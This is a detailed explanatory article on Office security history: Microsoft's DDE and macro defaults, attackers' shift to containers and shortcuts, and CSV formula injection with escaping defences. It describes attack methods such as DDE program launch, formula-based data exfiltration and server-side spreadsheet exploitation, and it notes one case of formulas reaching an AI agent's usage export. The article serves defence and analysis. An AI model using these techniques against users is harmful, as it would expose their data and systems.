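After the update of January 9, 2018, Excel still displayed a dialog by default before starting another program for DDE. The update added two settings for users and administrators, both initially off. The first blocked Excel from starting the program, as if the user had clicked No, without displaying the dialog. The second stopped Excel from looking for programs that were already running.

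The November advisory gives a likely reason for treating Excel differently from Word: "Excel depends on the DDE feature to launch documents." It doesn't elaborate, but it also mentions worksheets that update from a live feed, and a company that ran its business on such worksheets would quickly notice if they stopped updating. *Security baseline for Office 365 ProPlus (v1908, Sept 2019)* (Margosis, 2019), a set of security settings that Microsoft recommended to organisations, turned on both of Excel's switches. But it put them in a separate package that administrators could leave out, because some organisations probably still depended on DDE. Excel's clearer dialog may also have made a change seem less urgent.

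Excel's default changed in two stages. On August 13, 2019, Excel for Office 365 subscribers (version 1902 and later) stopped launching other programs for DDE unless someone turned this on. Microsoft extended the change to all supported versions on January 11, 2022, four years after it introduced the switch. Microsoft's support page for the 2022 update describes it as disabling DDE, but the details show that it disabled only the launching of programs. The update also didn't change the setting for anyone who had already chosen one.

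The same default applies today. According to Microsoft's *Manage DDE and OLE activation security settings in Excel*, Excel can find and use DDE programs that are already running but does not start others. Users can tick a box, which Microsoft labels "not recommended", to let Excel start them. If an administrator allows this for the whole organisation, users may be unable to turn it off on their own computers. The default also matters for CSV files, because a cell in one can contain a DDE request.

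Excel thus has the equivalent of Word's middle setting, but Microsoft has gone further with Word. Microsoft (2024) announced in August that from April 2025 it would remove the DDE functions it had disabled in Word in 2017, and that the registry setting for restoring them would stop working. Organisations that had turned DDE back on had had more than seven years to find a replacement. Excel's users have no such deadline. *Security Baseline for M365 Apps for enterprise v2512* (Munck, 2026) still keeps a complete block on DDE in a separate package, among the settings that Microsoft expects to cause problems for some organisations.

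## Macros from the internet blocked by default, 2022

Few people needed Word to start other programs through DDE, so Microsoft could turn that feature off for everyone. Too many companies relied on macros for Microsoft to do the same with them, so in 2022 it blocked macros only in files from the internet. To do this without asking the user, Office had to detect whether a file contained macros and determine where it came from, both of which it had been able to do for more than a decade.

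### File types with and without macros

*Introducing the Office (2007) Open XML File Formats* (Rice, 2006) describes Office 2007's new file formats for developers. A Word document in the new format is a ZIP archive that stores content such as text, styles, pictures and any VBA macros in separate parts. Files with the ordinary extensions (.docx, .xlsx and .pptx) are not allowed to contain the macro part. A file with macros has to be saved as a different type, with an extension ending in "m" instead of "x".

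In 1996, an attacker could disguise a Word template containing macros as an ordinary document by changing its extension. The new file formats prevented this. Rice writes that if Office finds code in a file of a macro-free type, it will not run the code, "without exception". This is structural separation, because the rule holds whatever the macro contains and whatever the user clicks. It also let mail filters use a file's name to determine whether Office would run macros in it.

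But Office 2007 still opened the old .doc and .xls files, whose names did not show whether they contained macros. Vikas, in *Protected View in Office 2010*, estimated that several billion old-format files were still in use. Attackers could also send the new macro-enabled file types and hope the recipient would allow the macros.

Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* acknowledges that most users had dismissed the earlier warnings to get on with their work. They had treated a colleague's spreadsheet and a stranger's attachment the same way. One design principle for Office 2007 was therefore to avoid asking users questions they might be unable to answer. But its notification bar still left users to decide whether to run a file's macros.

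### The Mark of the Web and Protected View

Windows could help Office distinguish a stranger's attachment from a colleague's spreadsheet. When a browser downloads a file or a user saves an email attachment, Windows adds a label called the Mark of the Web. The label records the file's zone as a number: 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the local intranet, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, Windows labels only files from zones 3 and 4.

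The label is stored separately from the file's content, so an attacker cannot change it by writing something in the document. It records only where the file came from, and it is easy to lose. According to Microsoft, disks with the older FAT32 file system cannot store it, and files that OneDrive synchronises to a computer do not receive it.

Office 2010 used the label to decide when to open a file in Protected View, a read-only mode. Word, for example, runs as two processes in this mode. One has very few rights and reads the document. The other has the user's normal rights, draws the surrounding window, and decides whether to grant the first process's requests for access to files or settings. Protected View was mainly meant to contain documents that exploited bugs in Office, but it also keeps macros from running.

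Vikas presented Protected View as a way to remove "are you sure" prompts. Outlook used to ask users whether an attachment came from a trustworthy source before opening it, a question Vikas considered extremely hard to answer without seeing the contents. Protected View let users read the document before deciding whether to click "Enable Editing".

But an attacker had written the contents. In the typical attack described in Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*, the attacker uses a message at the top of the document to tell readers to leave Protected View if they want to see the rest. As of March 2016, 98% of the Office-related threats that Microsoft's mail protection service detected in companies used macros.

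The feature let administrators block macros in files from the internet. An employee who left Protected View then saw a notice that the administrator had blocked the macros, and could not enable them from within the document. Microsoft later reported that customers' most common request was to have the feature in Office 2013 as well. But it protected only organisations whose administrators turned it on. Such policies still work only in Microsoft 365 Apps for enterprise, not in Apps for business.

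### One shutdown and one false start

Microsoft started with an older kind of macro. Excel 4.0 macros, which date from 1992, consist of commands in spreadsheet cells, as ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default* explains. So they look more like formulas than like the VBA macros that later replaced them. In July 2021, Microsoft added an optional setting to restrict them. On January 19, 2022, *Excel 4.0 (XLM) macros now restricted by default for customer protection* (Pidgeon, 2022) announced that this setting was now the default.

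The change reached organisations at different times because they receive new versions of Office through different update channels, some monthly and some only twice a year. Microsoft listed the new default as starting in October 2021 for its fastest regular channel and in July 2022 for its slowest.

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would also block VBA macros in files from the internet. *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (Ducklin, 2022) called the change "a long time coming". The change reached preview users on April 12. It was scheduled to reach the Current Channel, the fastest regular channel, on June 6, according to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks block Office macros* (2022).

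A month later Microsoft withdrew the default block. The company had not announced the rollback when an employee, Angela Robertson, confirmed in an online comment on July 6 that it had started "based on feedback received". The Hacker News' *Microsoft Quietly Rolls Back Plan to* (2022) quotes a company statement that the rollback was temporary and would allow changes to "enhance usability".

On July 20 Microsoft resumed the rollout. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* (2022) reports that the improvement Microsoft described was clearer instructions on what to do about, for example, files on SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing service) or in a shared network folder. ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022) found "surprisingly little information" about what had gone wrong.

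Those two examples suggest that the block had stopped macros in companies' own files. According to Microsoft's documentation, this can happen when employees reach a shared folder through its IP address instead of its name, because Office may then treat the folder as part of the internet. Microsoft began restoring the block to the Current Channel on July 27, then added it to the monthly channel for companies on October 11 and to the slowest channel on January 10, 2023.

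### How Office decides whether to run the macros

When somebody opens a file that contains macros and carries the Mark of the Web, Office makes a series of checks. In the subscription version for Windows, it stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. If the file is in a trusted location, the macros run.
2. If the macros have a valid signature from a trusted publisher, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy that allows or blocks such macros, Office follows it.
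4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the new default arrived, the macros run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

Only the last step was new in 2022. Before then, Office showed the bar with the "Enable Content" button at that step, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting.

Because Office checks for trusted locations first, a policy that blocks macros from the internet does not affect files stored in them. Microsoft therefore advises companies to use trusted locations sparingly and to control who can save files there. In versions sold for a single payment, such as Office 2019, the fourth check comes before the third, so if an employee enabled a file's macros before an administrator blocked them, the macros can still run.

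Excel add-ins, which are files that extend the program, follow a stricter rule. If an add-in carries the Mark of the Web, the user has to remove that label or put the file in a trusted location before it can run, even if it has a trusted signature.

None of the checks examines the code, so Office blocks the macros in a useful workbook from a new supplier just as it blocks a virus from a stranger.

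### A block without an "enable" button

The banner now says that Microsoft has blocked the macros because the source of the file is untrusted. Its only button, "Learn More", opens Microsoft's page *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*. The page asks whether the reader was expecting a file with macros and explains that most reading and editing does not require them.

Users can still run the macros, but not from the open document. They have to find the file in its folder, right-click it, open its properties and tick a box marked "Unblock". This removes the Mark of the Web, so Office no longer treats the file as coming from the internet. An attacker can put these instructions in an email too, but they are harder to follow than a request to click the button at the top of the page. Some users in the experiment by Gutfleisch and colleagues clicked that button out of habit, and the new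 banner doesn't have one.

Blocking by default inconveniences people who receive useful macros from outside. They can unblock each file individually or trust its publisher or folder, but those exemptions have the weaknesses already described.

The change applies only to Office on Windows. It first covered Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024.

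### What attackers sent instead

The email security company Proofpoint published the first widely reported figures in July 2022. Its report *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) counts campaigns, meaning groups of malicious emails that the company's researchers had examined by hand. The number of campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly reports a drop from just under 70 campaigns a month to just over 21 over the same period.

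Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Containers, such as ZIP archives and disk images, hold other files. Windows labelled the container when the user downloaded it but often did not label the files inside, so a document from a container could still show the old bar with the "Enable Content" button. Attackers could also avoid using Office by putting a program, or a shortcut that started one, in the container.

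Campaigns with shortcuts grew fastest, by 1,675%, though a rise that steep implies there were few in October 2021. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracked had started using shortcuts since February 2022. Proofpoint had also expected a move to Excel add-ins, but saw only a slight increase. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, found a similar trend to Proofpoint's. Its *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* reports that cases and samples involving container files rose by 173% from 2021 to 2022 at the centre it runs for state and local governments.

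CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023), which covers a later Proofpoint report, describes how attackers soon moved on from these replacements too. In November 2022 Microsoft partly fixed the problem that had made disk images attractive, and the main criminal groups used them much less afterwards. Shortcuts had already peaked in June and September. Some attackers turned to web pages sent as attachments, which assemble a malicious file in the victim's browser, and from December several groups used PDFs. TA570, a group that had relied almost entirely on macros before the block, later tried as many as six different methods in a single month.

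Files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, can contain other files, and several groups of attackers sent them in early 2023. Microsoft blocked dangerous types of embedded files in April, and IBM's X-Force team, which tracks malicious email, saw very little of this method after March. Disk images made up only about 4% of the containers and archives that IBM saw in 2023. Companies rarely receive disk images by email for legitimate reasons, so filters can treat them as suspicious. Filters cannot reject every web link or PDF, and attackers moved to those.

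### How much of the fall the block caused

By 2023 macros had almost disappeared from malicious email. IBM counted 93% fewer spam emails with malicious VBA documents than in the year before, and almost none after late March. In 2021 Proofpoint had seen nearly 700 campaigns that used VBA macros and almost as many that used Excel 4.0 macros, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

But the 66% fall that Proofpoint reported came too early to show the block working on users' computers. Proofpoint's count ended in June 2022. Preview users had received the block in April, and Current Channel users less than a month before the count ended. Companies on slower channels had not received it, so for most of the period most potential victims could still click "Enable Content".

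Attackers may have responded to Microsoft's announcement, which warned them months ahead that their main method would stop working and gave them a reason to test others. Proofpoint explains the shift this way. The restriction on Excel 4.0 macros, which began reaching users in October 2021, probably contributed, but it cannot explain the whole fall because the count for VBA macros alone dropped by about 70%.

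The activity of a few large groups also affects the figures. Proofpoint attributes a jump in Excel 4.0 campaigns in March 2022 to the group behind Emotet, whose activity dropped in April. Proofpoint (2023) reports that Emotet sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, over twice as many as the next group, but only intermittently. When only two months are compared, a pause by one group can look like a change among attackers generally.

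The later data are better evidence that the block worked, since a pause by one group would not have kept macros rare for the rest of 2023. The attackers' switch to containers also points to the block, because containers removed the label it depended on, and their use fell after Microsoft partly fixed that problem. Cisco Talos' *Following the LNK metadata trail* considers the move to shortcuts "likely sparked" by Microsoft's decision, and *TTP Advisory* (2022), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the new tactics as forced by the change. Better filters and the Excel 4.0 restriction probably helped, but the block and its announcement are the most likely cause of most of the lasting decline.

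We don't know how many infections this prevented, because Proofpoint counted campaigns and IBM counted emails. A group that replaces a macro with a shortcut file may infect just as many computers. Still, some replacements were less effective. The Office bug IBM saw most often in malicious email in 2023 was one Microsoft had fixed in November 2017, so it worked only on computers that had gone more than five years without the update.

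### Office documents in 2025 and 2026

In December, HP Wolf Security (2025) described macro malware as still an active threat in organisations with misconfigured settings. Its example was a set of fake purchase orders aimed at Chinese-speaking companies, with VBA macros that installed an information-stealing program.

It is no longer the main danger in HP's data. Keypoint Intelligence reports the company's figures for the last quarter of 2025, which cover threats that its software caught on customers' computers:

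| Type of file | Share of threats |
|---|---|
| Scripts and programs | 38% |
| Archives | 36% |
| Office documents | 11% |
| PDFs | 8% |
| Spreadsheets | 4% |

The 15% for documents and spreadsheets together is an upper limit for macros sent directly in Office files, because an Office document can exploit a bug or contain a malicious link instead of a macro. Archives may contain more Office files.

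Some recent attacks use Office documents that contain no executable code. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that Word documents accounted for 40% of QR code phishing attacks in June. That share is high partly because malicious PDFs declined, and QR code phishing as a whole fell from about 6 million emails a week in April to about 1 million by the end of June. Word only has to display the QR code as a picture. The reader then scans it with a phone, where Office's macro settings have no effect.

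## Formula injection through CSV exports

A CSV file cannot contain macros, so Microsoft's 2022 block does not stop formula injection. An employee also downloads the file from a company system they use every day, rather than receiving it from a stranger.

### From a web form to a spreadsheet

*The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection* (Mauer, 2017) uses a time-tracking application as an example. Employees record their hours and can see only their own entries. An administrator can see everyone's entries and sometimes exports them all to a CSV file.

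Suppose an employee types =2+5 as the description of an afternoon's work. The form accepts it, because a description may contain any characters, and the application stores it in the database as text. Protection against SQL injection doesn't help, because the database already treats the entry as data. When an administrator requests an export, the application copies the entry into the file between two commas. When the administrator opens the file, Excel calculates the sum and shows 7. Excel still calculated the sum when Mauer put quotation marks around the entry.

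Every program before the spreadsheet handled the entry correctly. A tester who checked only the application's own pages would find nothing wrong, because the fault appears in another company's program on the administrator's computer.

The sum is harmless, but the employee's formula is now in a file with everybody's entries, where it can refer to other cells. It also runs with the administrator's access instead of the employee's.

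Miller (2018) points out in *Server-side Spreadsheet Injections* that an attacker has to control the beginning of a cell. Almost any field that reaches an export can give an attacker that control. Formula injection is CWE-1236 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw, and several public databases list reported cases under that number. *CWE-1236*, from Luxembourg's computer incident centre CIRCL, includes a June 2026 advisory for the online-shop software Spree, whose customer export included names, email addresses and shipping addresses that customers had entered.

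In Snipe-IT, which companies use to track equipment, the formula could come from a value that does not appear on any form. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* explains that the program stored the identifying text sent by each user's browser, then wrote it into an activity report. Records of conversations with AI agents can also contain formulas. GCVE's *CWE-1236* contains a September 2026 advisory for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Someone who could influence a session's label or first message could place a formula in the usage export. OpenClaw "itself does not evaluate the formula", according to the advisory, but the agent's operator might open the export in a spreadsheet.

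### What the published attacks could do

James Kettle of the security company Context described the technique in August 2014 in *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, using the example of an online shop. A customer enters a formula as a delivery address. In the administrator's list of recent purchases, the cell looks like an error message with a link to more information. If the administrator clicks the link, it sends the contents of other cells to the attacker, which may include other customers' payment details. According to Miller, Excel gave no warning about this kind of link.

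Formulas could also start programs through DDE. OpenOffice and LibreOffice normally showed a warning first, but Kettle found that when the formula came from a CSV file, the program started before the warning appeared. Context reported this on July 9, 2014. LibreOffice fixed it the next day and OpenOffice on August 21.

Excel displayed two warnings before starting a program, both advising users to refuse if they did not trust the file's source. Kettle considered this a serious problem because administrators do trust a file they have just exported from their own website. Mauer added that technically knowledgeable people might be at greater risk, since they "know" that a CSV file is only text. The Mark of the Web would not help an administrator decide either, because it can record that the file came from the company's website but not that a stranger wrote one of the cells.

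Kettle's link worked only if the user clicked it, and the post listed stealing data without a click as a goal for further research. Mauer showed how to do this in Google Sheets. Some Sheets functions fetch material from a web address, and a formula can build that address from the contents of other cells. The request then sends those contents to whoever runs the server. In 2017, Sheets sent such requests without warning the user.

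Miller, who worked for the security company Bishop Fox, used this method in an authorised test of a client's application. The application exported its user list to Google Sheets so that an administrator could edit many accounts at once. Miller put a formula in the notes field of a user profile and received the whole list. The formula recalculated whenever a cell changed, so Miller also received each later edit, which could include default passwords for new accounts. Google's servers, not the administrator's browser, sent the data, so monitoring the administrator's computer could not have caught it.

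Starting other programs from Excel has become harder since its default changed in 2022. In an August 2025 advisory for UnoPim, a program for managing product information, reproducing the attack on Office 2021 requires first turning on the setting that lets Excel start other programs. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity, but a February 2024 record for the library system Koha describes the same kind of attack and rates it high. A severity rating may therefore be a poor guide to whether an attack works on a computer with default settings.

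### Spreadsheets that open on a server

Some online services open spreadsheets automatically, so nobody sees a warning. In 2018, Miller found two such services, one that converted uploaded files into images and another that let customers sign documents online.

Miller sent the image service a workbook with a simple addition and got back an image showing the result. The server might not have done the sum, because a workbook also stores the last result of each formula. Miller then uploaded a workbook with a formula that gives the current time. The image showed the time of the conversion, so the server must have evaluated the formula.

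The service ran Excel on a Windows server, controlled by software that bypassed the security dialogs. Miller used DDE to start a program there. The server's cloud account had more rights than it needed, and Miller used it to reach the company's data stores and encryption keys.

The signing service was better protected. It blocked most outgoing connections and ran each conversion on a short-lived machine, so Miller lost access after about 30 seconds each time. Miller could still run commands, but praised both measures for limiting the damage.

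Both clients said they needed to evaluate formulas and first tried to filter out the dangerous ones. Miller got past the filters by rearranging the formulas, for example by nesting functions. A converter can avoid the problem by displaying the results already stored in the workbook or by showing the formulas as text. PortSwigger's *Web servers are vulnerable to spreadsheet-based attacks, new research indicates* quotes Miller as expecting more such flaws to appear as companies moved document conversion from desktop computers to online services.

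### What the 2025 study found

Karl and colleagues compared eight spreadsheet applications in the first part of their study, listing the browser and desktop versions of Excel separately. The table shows what formulas could do in each, according to their slides.

| Application | Join a range of cells | Send a web request | Start a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel, browser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Excel, desktop | Yes | Yes | On Windows only |
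| Google Sheets | Yes | No | No |
| Zoho Sheets | Yes | No | No |
| LibreOffice | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenOffice | No | Yes | No |
| Apple Numbers | Yes | No | No |
| OnlyOffice | Yes | No | No |
| Airtable | No | No | No |

Joining a range lets one formula send many cells at once. The entry for Google Sheets differs from what Mauer and Miller found, probably because Google had since started blocking outside requests until a user allows them. The entry for Excel on Windows seems to describe what the program can do once someone changes its default settings.

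The researchers then looked for applications that let users put formulas into an export. A formula enters the database in one request and leaves it in another, perhaps months later, so a tool that follows only single requests would miss the connection. Their tool, CSVScan, examines source code in two phases, first finding the database entries whose contents a user can control, then checking whether any reach a CSV export.

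The researchers started with 156 code repositories. Of these, 107 contained applications, 66 of the applications could be built, and CSVScan could analyse 45. It found a complete path from user input to a CSV export in eight. The researchers judged four of the eight to be exploitable in realistic conditions, meaning that an ordinary user could attack someone with more rights. According to the slides, some of the other four had no separate user roles, so there was nobody with greater access to attack, and some let a user insert only a number.

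Four of the 45 applications were exploitable, or about 9%, but this rate can't be generalised to all software because the study covered only open-source Java applications that the researchers could build and analyse. Judging by their names, several of the eight are small projects, such as a demonstration shop and an invoice system. A commercial product may have had more security reviews, but it probably also has more exports. The slides cite earlier reports of formula injection in products from Workday, IBM and SAP, so large companies have made the same mistake.

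The result for software libraries may matter more, because developers usually write CSV files with a ready-made library. The four unprotected libraries were the ones the applications in the study used: Apache Commons CSV, FastCSV, OpenCSV and SuperCSV. A developer who used one of them as intended would produce an unsafe export unless they already knew about the problem.

### Counting the reports

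MITRE's *CWE-1236*, the catalogue entry itself, dates from the catalogue's February 2020 edition. In October 2026, GCVE's database linked 440 records to it.

GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists fewer separate flaws than entries, because it includes both official vulnerability records and advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the two can describe the same flaw. At least one entry, a memory error in a hardware-testing program, is unrelated to spreadsheets and was listed by mistake.

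Other flaws never reach the list because some companies don't accept reports of them. OWASP notes that "quite a few" bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for finding flaws, exclude formula injection. The count depends partly on who considers it a flaw. It also doesn't show how often criminals use the technique, since most records come from product testing. MITRE rates the likelihood of harm as low and mentions that current versions of Excel warn users.

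### Who should fix it

The application that exports a CSV file and the spreadsheet program that opens it usually come from different companies. Kettle held the application ultimately responsible, because it puts text from strangers into a file meant for a spreadsheet. MITRE also locates the weakness in the export feature. Mauer blamed spreadsheet programs for evaluating text that the CSV format does not define as a formula.

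Google agrees with Mauer on this point and doesn't open a bug when someone reports formula injection in its exports. It argues that only some programs that open CSV files evaluate formulas. Changing the spreadsheet program would also protect users from every unsafe export at once, while changing one exporter protects only that exporter's users.

But Google's example of a proper fix is Excel's warning, the kind Kettle and Mauer had criticised for asking administrators whether they trusted their own systems. The warning is also useless on a server like those Miller tested. Google's argument would be stronger if spreadsheet programs treated every cell in a CSV file as text unless the user chose otherwise.

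Google's own spreadsheet did not follow this principle at first. NotSoSecure's *Data Exfiltration via Formula Injection #Part1* describes how the security company's researchers submitted a formula through Google Forms, which can send answers straight to a spreadsheet. Google added an apostrophe so that the formula stayed text. When the researchers imported a similar formula from a CSV file into the same spreadsheet, Sheets ran it and sent them other people's answers. Google had protected the route from Forms to Sheets, where it controlled both ends, but not the CSV import, where its policy says the fix belongs.

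The makers of DokuWiki, a program for running wikis, took the same position as Google. SEC Consult's *Dokuwiki CSV Formula Injection Vulnerability* reported that anyone registering an account could put a formula in the "Real Name" field, which an administrator might later export. The makers replied that this was not a security problem in their software and declined to change it. Debian Linux's *CVE-2018-15474* lists the report as a "non-issue", while NIST classified it as formula injection.

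Turecek's *Should We Care About Formula Injection?* lists several other reasons developers have given for refusing, collected for a conference talk. One developer argued that an attacker could do the same thing by emailing somebody a malicious CSV file. But the recipient has more reason to trust an export, and the export already contains the data the attacker wants, whereas an emailed file would contain only what the attacker had put in it.

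Another developer objected that escaping changes the data and would disrupt people who open the files in safe programs. This is the best argument against making exporters responsible. Mauer recommended putting a tab at the start of suspicious cells but admitted that other programs importing the file will treat the tab as part of the data. Mauer therefore advised escaping files meant for people to read in a spreadsheet and leaving files meant for other software unchanged, but offered no practical solution for a file that has to serve both purposes.

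Exporters also have to know how each spreadsheet program behaves. MITRE rates escaping as only moderately effective because the programs differ. tomemelko's *Add unicode chars to formula escape*, written to the developers of a CSV library, explains that Apple Numbers converts some unusual Unicode characters into ordinary equals signs. An exporter that checked only for the ordinary sign would miss them. But MITRE gives relying on the spreadsheet program for protection an even lower rating, "limited", because it often depends on users opening files safely.

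Mauer thought it impractical to expect developers to protect their exports, since an ordinary developer had no reason to suspect a problem. That argument was more convincing in 2017 than it is now that OWASP and MITRE have published advice. But developers who know about the problem can still miss some of the places that need protection. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a May 2026 flaw in the time-tracking program Kimai, which already had a function for cleaning dangerous text but did not apply it to tag names. According to a June advisory, two parts of the budgeting program Actual wrote CSV files with different code, and fixing one would not fix the other.

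### Why libraries leave it to developers

A library could protect many applications at once. In May 2020, a contributor to Papa Parse, a CSV library for JavaScript, proposed an option to put an apostrophe in front of cells that looked like formulas (wcerfgba, 2020, *Protection against CSV injection attacks*). One of the maintainers liked the idea of turning it on by default.

Another participant, Dylan Lingelbach, found it odd for a CSV library to change a file that might never be opened in a spreadsheet. The security company Snyk had published an advisory about Papa Parse, and Lingelbach said the advisory made no sense because "by that logic every text editor has the same vulnerability". Snyk said it had published the advisory by mistake and withdrew it. The contributor then proposed leaving the option off by default, and Papa Parse 5.3.0 added it.

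The text editor comparison is reasonable for a CSV library, which writes whatever text the developer passes to it and has no information about where that text came from. It doesn't excuse developers who add an export button for administrators, because those developers know who filled in the form and can guess that administrators will open the file in Excel.

In 2022 Papa Parse's creator, mholt, wrote that interpreting data was out of scope for a CSV parser and would cause more security problems than it solved. Lightrun's *Protection against CSV injection attacks* reproduces the comment. The Kimai flaw supports mholt's view. Kimai exported to Excel's XLSX format, which can store text and formulas as different types of cell, but the library it used converted any text beginning with an equals sign into a formula cell. Excel would have displayed the text if the library had left it unchanged.

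Still, an option that is off by default protects only developers who already know they need it. The four Java libraries in the 2025 study lacked even that. In Lightrun's *The library is vulnerable to the CSV injection*, a user of another library, SheetJS, accepted that the behaviour came from Excel but still asked for optional escaping. A maintainer later invited a different user to add an escaping function to the project's wiki.

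Spreadsheet makers could solve the problem most completely. Mauer doubted that they would, since Excel has to support millions of existing spreadsheets. But Excel could treat cells in CSV files as text and still evaluate formulas in its own workbooks, which would affect only people who deliberately put formulas in CSV files. As long as spreadsheet programs evaluate formulas in CSV files by default, applications that export data for use in spreadsheets need to protect those exports.

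### Google Sheets asks for permission

Google has since changed Sheets to prevent the silent leak that Mauer described. Poehnelt (2024) reports in *Google Sheets API* that Sheets now blocks formulas from exchanging data with outside addresses until a user grants permission. Sheets still evaluates =2+5 because that formula sends no data.

Google's *Learn more about Import functions* says that a banner appears when a spreadsheet first contains one of four import functions or the function that loads an image. The banner warns that the spreadsheet can send data to outside parties and receive data from them. The functions stay blocked until someone with editing rights clicks "Allow access". Ignoring the banner is therefore safe, whereas Miller's formula in 2018 needed no further action once the administrator had opened the spreadsheet.

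The permission covers the whole spreadsheet, and Sheets requests it only once. Opening an export as a new spreadsheet should trigger the request. But if an administrator adds the export to a spreadsheet that already has permission, as NotSoSecure's researchers did with their CSV file, a stranger's formula may be able to use the earlier approval. Users can withdraw the permission only by restoring an older version of the spreadsheet and removing the functions.

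The request is also hard to interpret. On the forum of Tiller, a personal finance spreadsheet service, susantillermoney complained in *Unresolvable error message* that the banner offered "Learn more" and "Allow access" but no way to cancel. The user had not changed any formulas and found Google's explanation too technical. Another member suggested that the cause might be the Tiller logo, which some of the spreadsheets load from the web. The user, who had hesitated because the banner did not make clear who would receive access, then allowed it.

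Google lets developers skip the question by having a program grant the permission for a spreadsheet in advance. This is useful for automatic reports that contain pictures, but if the spreadsheet also contains customers' entries, a formula in one of them can contact an outside address without the administrator seeing the banner.

Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets* describes another defence, available to companies with certain paid editions. An administrator can block spreadsheets from contacting any web address that is not on an approved list, which limits where a formula can send data even after an employee has clicked "Allow access". By default, Google allows every address.

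## Making spreadsheet text stay text: escaping and import settings

Google's permission banner limits where a formula in Sheets can send data, but Sheets still evaluates the formula. To keep a customer's entry as text, either the exporting application must change it or the spreadsheet program must read it differently.

### What quotation marks do in a CSV file

In a CSV file, double quotes around an address such as "12 High Street, Leeds" keep its comma from starting a new column. Under the rules Shafranovich documented, the exporter also doubles each double quote inside such a field.

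A spreadsheet program uses the quotes in a CSV file to find where each field ends, then discards them before it classifies the field as a number, date, formula or text. It therefore treats =1+2 the same way with or without quotes.

OWASP warns that checking the first character of a user's entry is not enough. An entry may begin with an ordinary letter and contain a comma followed by an equals sign. If the exporter leaves out the quotes around the entry, the comma ends the cell and the next cell starts with the equals sign, which can turn it into a formula.

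### An apostrophe that disappears

Under OWASP's escaping rule, the exporter puts an apostrophe in front of the field's content, doubles any double quotes in it, and wraps the whole field in double quotes. In one of OWASP's examples, a user enters `=1+2";=1+2`. The double quote could close the field early, and the semicolon, which some spreadsheets use instead of a comma to separate cells, could start a new cell with the second sum. Escaping turns the input into `"'=1+2"";=1+2"`, which stays in one cell that begins with an apostrophe.

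The apostrophe comes from an Excel convention. If someone types '=1+2 into a cell, Excel hides the apostrophe and treats the rest as text. But *Escape Excel* (Welsh, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) points out that an apostrophe read from a file shows up as an extra character. So in a freshly opened export, the escaping works only because the cell no longer begins with an equals sign.

The protection can vanish when somebody edits the file. xxgreg (2021), in *Suggested CSV Injection mitigation does not survive saving and re-opening in Excel*, an issue filed on OWASP's GitHub page, gave these steps:

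1. The file contains '=1+2 in double quotes, as OWASP recommends.
2. A user opens it in Excel, selects the cell and then moves to another one.
3. The user saves the file, which now contains =1+2 without the apostrophe or the quotes.
4. When somebody opens the file again, the cell shows 3.

Excel probably handles the cell's content as if the user had typed it. The apostrophe then becomes a hidden mark meaning "text", and a CSV file has nowhere to store it. xxgreg thought Microsoft should fix this in Excel, but wanted a way to protect users in the meantime.

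OWASP's *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026) tells testers to save the exported file in Excel and open it again. A tester who opened it only once would miss a formula that comes back after a colleague corrects a few entries, saves the file and passes it on.

### Tab or apostrophe

xxgreg mentioned a possible solution: start the cell with a tab, which keeps Excel from removing the quotes. Symfony, a framework for building websites in PHP, already offered this. From version 4.1, developers could turn on a setting that put a tab before any cell beginning with an equals, plus, minus or at sign. OWASP then added the tab and the carriage return to its list of dangerous first characters, so Symfony was protecting cells with a character that OWASP told developers to avoid. Symfony issued a security advisory about its own setting and switched to the apostrophe.

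GCVE's database dates the official record of Symfony's flaw to November 24, 2021. The same day, xxgreg reported that the apostrophe disappeared and suggested using a tab.

OWASP's 2026 guide recommends a tab inside a quoted field as the method that survives saving in Excel. It still lists the tab among the characters that may trigger a formula, and advises developers to test their chosen method in the spreadsheet programs their users have.

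The list of dangerous characters keeps growing. MITRE lists four, and OWASP's original page lists six. The 2026 guide adds the line feed and the double-width versions of the usual signs, which some programs treat like the ordinary ones, depending on language settings. The code in *Remediating CSV Injection Attacks in ColdFusion* also escapes the vertical bar because the developer's security testers had mentioned it, though OWASP had not.

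### What escaping does to honest data

If an exporter puts an apostrophe before every minus sign, a refund of -40 becomes text, and Excel leaves it out when adding up the column. xxgreg pointed out that an application can often forbid entries that start with an equals or at sign, but it cannot forbid negative numbers.

An exporter can avoid some of this damage by checking each value's data type before writing the file. csv-pipe's *Security* describes an optional setting in the library that escapes text values and leaves numbers, dates and true-or-false values unchanged. A refund stored as a number therefore stays a number, but the library still adds the apostrophe to a refund stored as text, or to a phone number that begins with a plus sign.

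Shafranovich's 2024 draft suggests that people reading CSV files should filter out the characters that some programs interpret as code. Filtering could do more harm than escaping. If the filter removed minus signs, a refund of 40 would become a payment of 40, and nothing in the cell would show the change.

Excel can also damage harmless text that is left unescaped. At the cancer centre where Welsh and colleagues worked, a note describing a tissue sample might read "++ stain intensity". Excel treats the note as a formula and displays an error.

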